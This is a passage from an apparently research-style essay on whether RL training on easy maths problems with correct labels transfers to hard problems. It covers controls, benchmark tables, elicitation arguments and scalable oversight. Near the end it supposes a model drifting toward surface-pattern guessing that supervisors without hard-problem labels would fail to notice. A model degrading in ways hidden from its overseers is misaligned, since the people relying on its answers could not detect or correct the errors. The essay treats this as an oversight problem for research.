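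Minerva Math provides the best evidence that something else remains. The same audit found almost no sign that the 7B model had memorized it, and a remainder of 33 questions is harder to dismiss than one of half a problem. Comparing against the format run on the sail problem itself reduces the remainder to 7.7 points, or 21 questions. If the two trained models disagree on a quarter of the questions, this difference is about two and a half standard errors. But there is only one run of each kind, and the checkpoints were chosen by their scores on these same tests.

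Label correctness mattered even less on OlympiadBench than on MATH-500. Training on all 1,209 problems gave a score of 33.6% with correct labels and 32.3% with 90% of the labels wrong.

### A controlled measure of transfer

A claim of transfer needs a comparison between two training runs on the same easy problems, one with correct labels and one with a reward that says nothing about correctness. If S is the average score on a clean set of hard problems, then

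transfer = (S_correct − S_untrained) − (S_control − S_untrained) = S_correct − S_control

The untrained score cancels out, so a badly measured baseline doesn't affect the result.

The control run should use whichever of the format and random rewards works better. If both make the model worse, the untrained model is the fairer comparison. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, for example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11.8 points higher on MATH-500 with correct rewards than with random ones, but only 6.1 points higher than it did before training.

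Five controls make the measure credible, listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Give the untrained model its best prompt. This rules out gains that only make up for a poor prompt. With the solved sail problem in its prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 41.3% on OlympiadBench and 13.3% on AIME 2025. After training on that problem, it scored 39.1% and 10.8%.
2. Train on the same easy problems with format rewards and with random rewards. This rules out gains that come from finishing more answers, or from any other change that doesn't depend on correct labels.
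3. Test on hard problems that the model can't have seen. This rules out recall.
4. Repeat the experiment on several model families. This rules out a quirk of one company's pre-training data.
5. Run many seeds, report the average, and choose the checkpoint without looking at the test. This rules out luck. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, one OLMo 2 checkpoint went from 3.5% to 55% in its best run with correct rewards, but its average was only 31.1%.

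A stricter version of the prompt control also trains the base model on the format of the test. Lyu describes a 2026 study in which Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel did this for every model, using reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself. The gap between fine-tuned models and their base models then largely disappeared.

The clean test also has to be large. Suppose the difference between two trained models' success rates varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 30 points. An average difference of 3 points would then reach two standard errors only with about 400 problems, and an AIME has 30.

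Wang and colleagues' results on other models show why one model family and one benchmark are not enough to establish transfer. Each row gives the effect of training on the sail problem.

| Model | Gain on MATH-500 | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +40.4 points | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +36.8 points | 4.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +28.2 points | 6.7% | 10.8% |
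| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +7.0 points | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +5.0 points | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | +1.2 points | 6.7% | 12.1% |

The model with the largest gain on MATH-500 got worse on AIME 2025, and the model with the smallest gain on MATH-500 improved the most on AIME 2025. None of the AIME changes exceeds two problems, so this ordering may be due to chance. But it does not support the assumption that a large gain on MATH-500 predicts a gain on harder, newer problems.

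### From grade-school problems to competition problems

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* includes a typical easy-to-hard experiment. The researchers trained a model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tested it on MATH-500. Strict grading required the right answer inside the wrapper that training had rewarded, and lenient grading ignored the wrapper. Accuracy rose by 13 points under strict grading and by 3 under lenient grading, so about 77% of the apparent transfer came from learning the answer format.

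The study also looked for the source of such gains in the model's internal activity, mainly in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into features that people can often interpret. Training strengthened features for arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the edges of formulas, and weakened features for units and the things a problem is about.

Adding the strengthened features to the untrained model's activity, without changing its weights, raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Lenient accuracy changed modestly. This is good evidence that most of the strict gain came from how the model presented its answers, although it isn't a label-free control because the features came from a model trained on correct labels.

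The other controls would have to test the 3-point gain on MATH-500 under lenient scoring. That gain would be 15 questions if the researchers used the full set of 500, or about four if they used 120, which would fit the fractions they report for the steering experiment. Testing a gain that small would take several seeds. A random-reward run on the same GSM8K problems would show whether the gain depends on correct labels, and a newer test would show whether it depends on recall. For now, at most 3 of the 13 points of apparent transfer could be mathematical.

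Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when training continued for another 2,000 steps after the model seemed to have stopped improving. Better formatting can't explain that rise, though the model finishing more of its answers might. About 86% of the feature strengthening had happened in the first 50 steps. A short run may therefore mostly measure format, so easy-to-hard experiments should continue well past that early phase.

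### The distance between easy and hard

If transfer is real, it should probably weaken as the test problems get further from the training problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found this across several model families. The study sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels using item response theory, a statistical method that estimated each question's difficulty from how models performed on it. Training on one level helped less as the gap to the test level grew, whether the test was harder or easier.

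Format repair should follow a different pattern, because it depends on how many answers the untrained model leaves unfinished or unreadable. A gain that stays large regardless of the test's difficulty would therefore be a reason to suspect format repair. The sail-problem results are too noisy to distinguish the two patterns. The gain beyond the format reward falls from 7.8 points on MATH-500 to 5.7 on the AMC, 3.6 on OlympiadBench and 1.7 on AIME 2025, but the gains on Minerva Math (12.2) and AIME 2024 (7.1) don't fit this decline.

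*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* reports more positive results. Training only on easy instances improved performance on hard ones with every method tested except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO helped most. But performance barely improved, or even fell, when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. Fixing a general problem, such as unfinished answers, should have helped there too. The gain on hard instances may therefore reflect a learned procedure, though it could also come from learning a format specific to the representation used in training.

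Training on easy problems can also make a model worse. *Chart-RL* (2026) trained a model to read charts. With easy training tasks, accuracy on those tasks quickly reached about 90% and then barely improved, while scores on two separate chart benchmarks fell by about 1%. With hard training tasks, accuracy started at about 20% and kept improving, and both benchmark scores rose substantially.

This is a problem for the plan to supervise strong models with easy labels. A strong model may always solve the problems that people can label most reliably, and a group of rollouts that are all correct gives GRPO no signal. The useful problems are those that people can label but the model still sometimes gets wrong, and there may be fewer of them as models improve.

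### The case for elicitation

Many researchers would not regard elicitation as a failure. Those who study generalization from easy or weak supervision, including Burns et al. (2024) and Hase et al. (2024), hope that a capable model already has much of what a hard task requires and that limited supervision can bring it out. Easy labels don't have to teach hard skills for this to work. On this view, it is very encouraging that one slightly wrong label can produce most of the gain from 1,209 labels.

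*Probe with Participation Trophies* offers a way to make this precise. The answer to a well-posed maths problem is fully determined by the question, so in the language of information theory

H(Y | X) = 0

where X is the question, Y the answer and H the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. In this sense, no amount of training can add information about the answer. Training can only change how easily the model extracts it. An objection that RLVR "only" makes existing knowledge more usable therefore proves less than it seems to.

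Reliability also matters more when nobody can check the answers. A base model may produce the right answer somewhere among 256 attempts, but a user who can't recognize it can't pick it out. A model that is usually right is useful to that user even if it solves no problems that the base model can't.

These are good arguments for valuing elicitation, but they don't show that the gains depend on easy labels. If a random reward or a better prompt brings out the same ability, the experiment shows that the model already had the ability and that it was easy to elicit. It doesn't show that easy labels give a supervisor the control they need over what a model does on hard problems.

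Wang and colleagues' runs with altered labels provide some evidence of control. The model reached 17.9% on AIME 2024 when the sail problem had its correct label, 12.7. It reached 9.2% with the wrong label of 4, and 9.6% with a number it would never guess. The correct label outperformed the label of 4 by 2.6 problems on the AIME and by 82 questions, or 16.4 points, on MATH-500. The content of one easy label therefore seems to have affected performance on many other problems.

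Shao and colleagues found that labels had much less influence with a larger training set, where incorrect labels produced a gain only five points smaller than correct ones did. That might be a welcome sign of robustness to labeling mistakes, but it is discouraging for anyone who wants the labels to determine what the model learns.

### When the ability is missing

Training can elicit only abilities that a model already has. After training on all 1,209 problems, the general model Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 3.2% to 57.2% on MATH-500, but from 1.7% to 0.8% on AIME 2025, or from four right answers out of 240 to two. The simplest explanation is that training helped the model finish and format solutions to problems it was already capable of solving, which included almost no AIME problems.

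The early OLMo 2 checkpoints are an even clearer case, because they barely improved on simple word problems even with correct rewards. At that stage, the model needed more pre-training, and better labels would not have helped.

Training directly on hard problems has the same limit, since a model that never finds a correct solution earns no reward. The method in *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems in easier forms and adjusts the difficulty as the model improves. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods, but more than four-fifths remained unsolved.

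### When nobody can check the answers

The controlled measure of transfer needs a score on hard problems, so someone must know the answers. In competition mathematics, researchers can hide the hard labels during training and use them only for the test. They can't do this for the tasks that make easy-to-hard generalization attractive, so they must assume that a result from mathematics carries over. If transfer shrinks with distance, that assumption is weakest for the tasks that most depend on it.

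Labels on easy problems may also fail to distinguish a good method from a bad one. Suppose a model sometimes works carefully and sometimes guesses from surface patterns. On easy problems, careful work is right 99% of the time and guessing 97%. On hard problems, the figures are 60% and 10%. If the model is trained on the easy problems, careful work earns a reward only two percentage points more often than guessing, so chance or a quirk of the training algorithm could easily lead the model to guess more. Its score on easy problems would hardly change, and without labels for the hard ones, nobody would notice that it was getting more of them wrong.

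Partial checks might help. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* uses experts who can't confirm an answer but can rule one out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses breaking a hard task into parts that people can judge, then using those judgments to test whether a model has generalized properly from its training task. It also warns that such methods might not work on loosely defined research tasks, which are among those people most want to automate.
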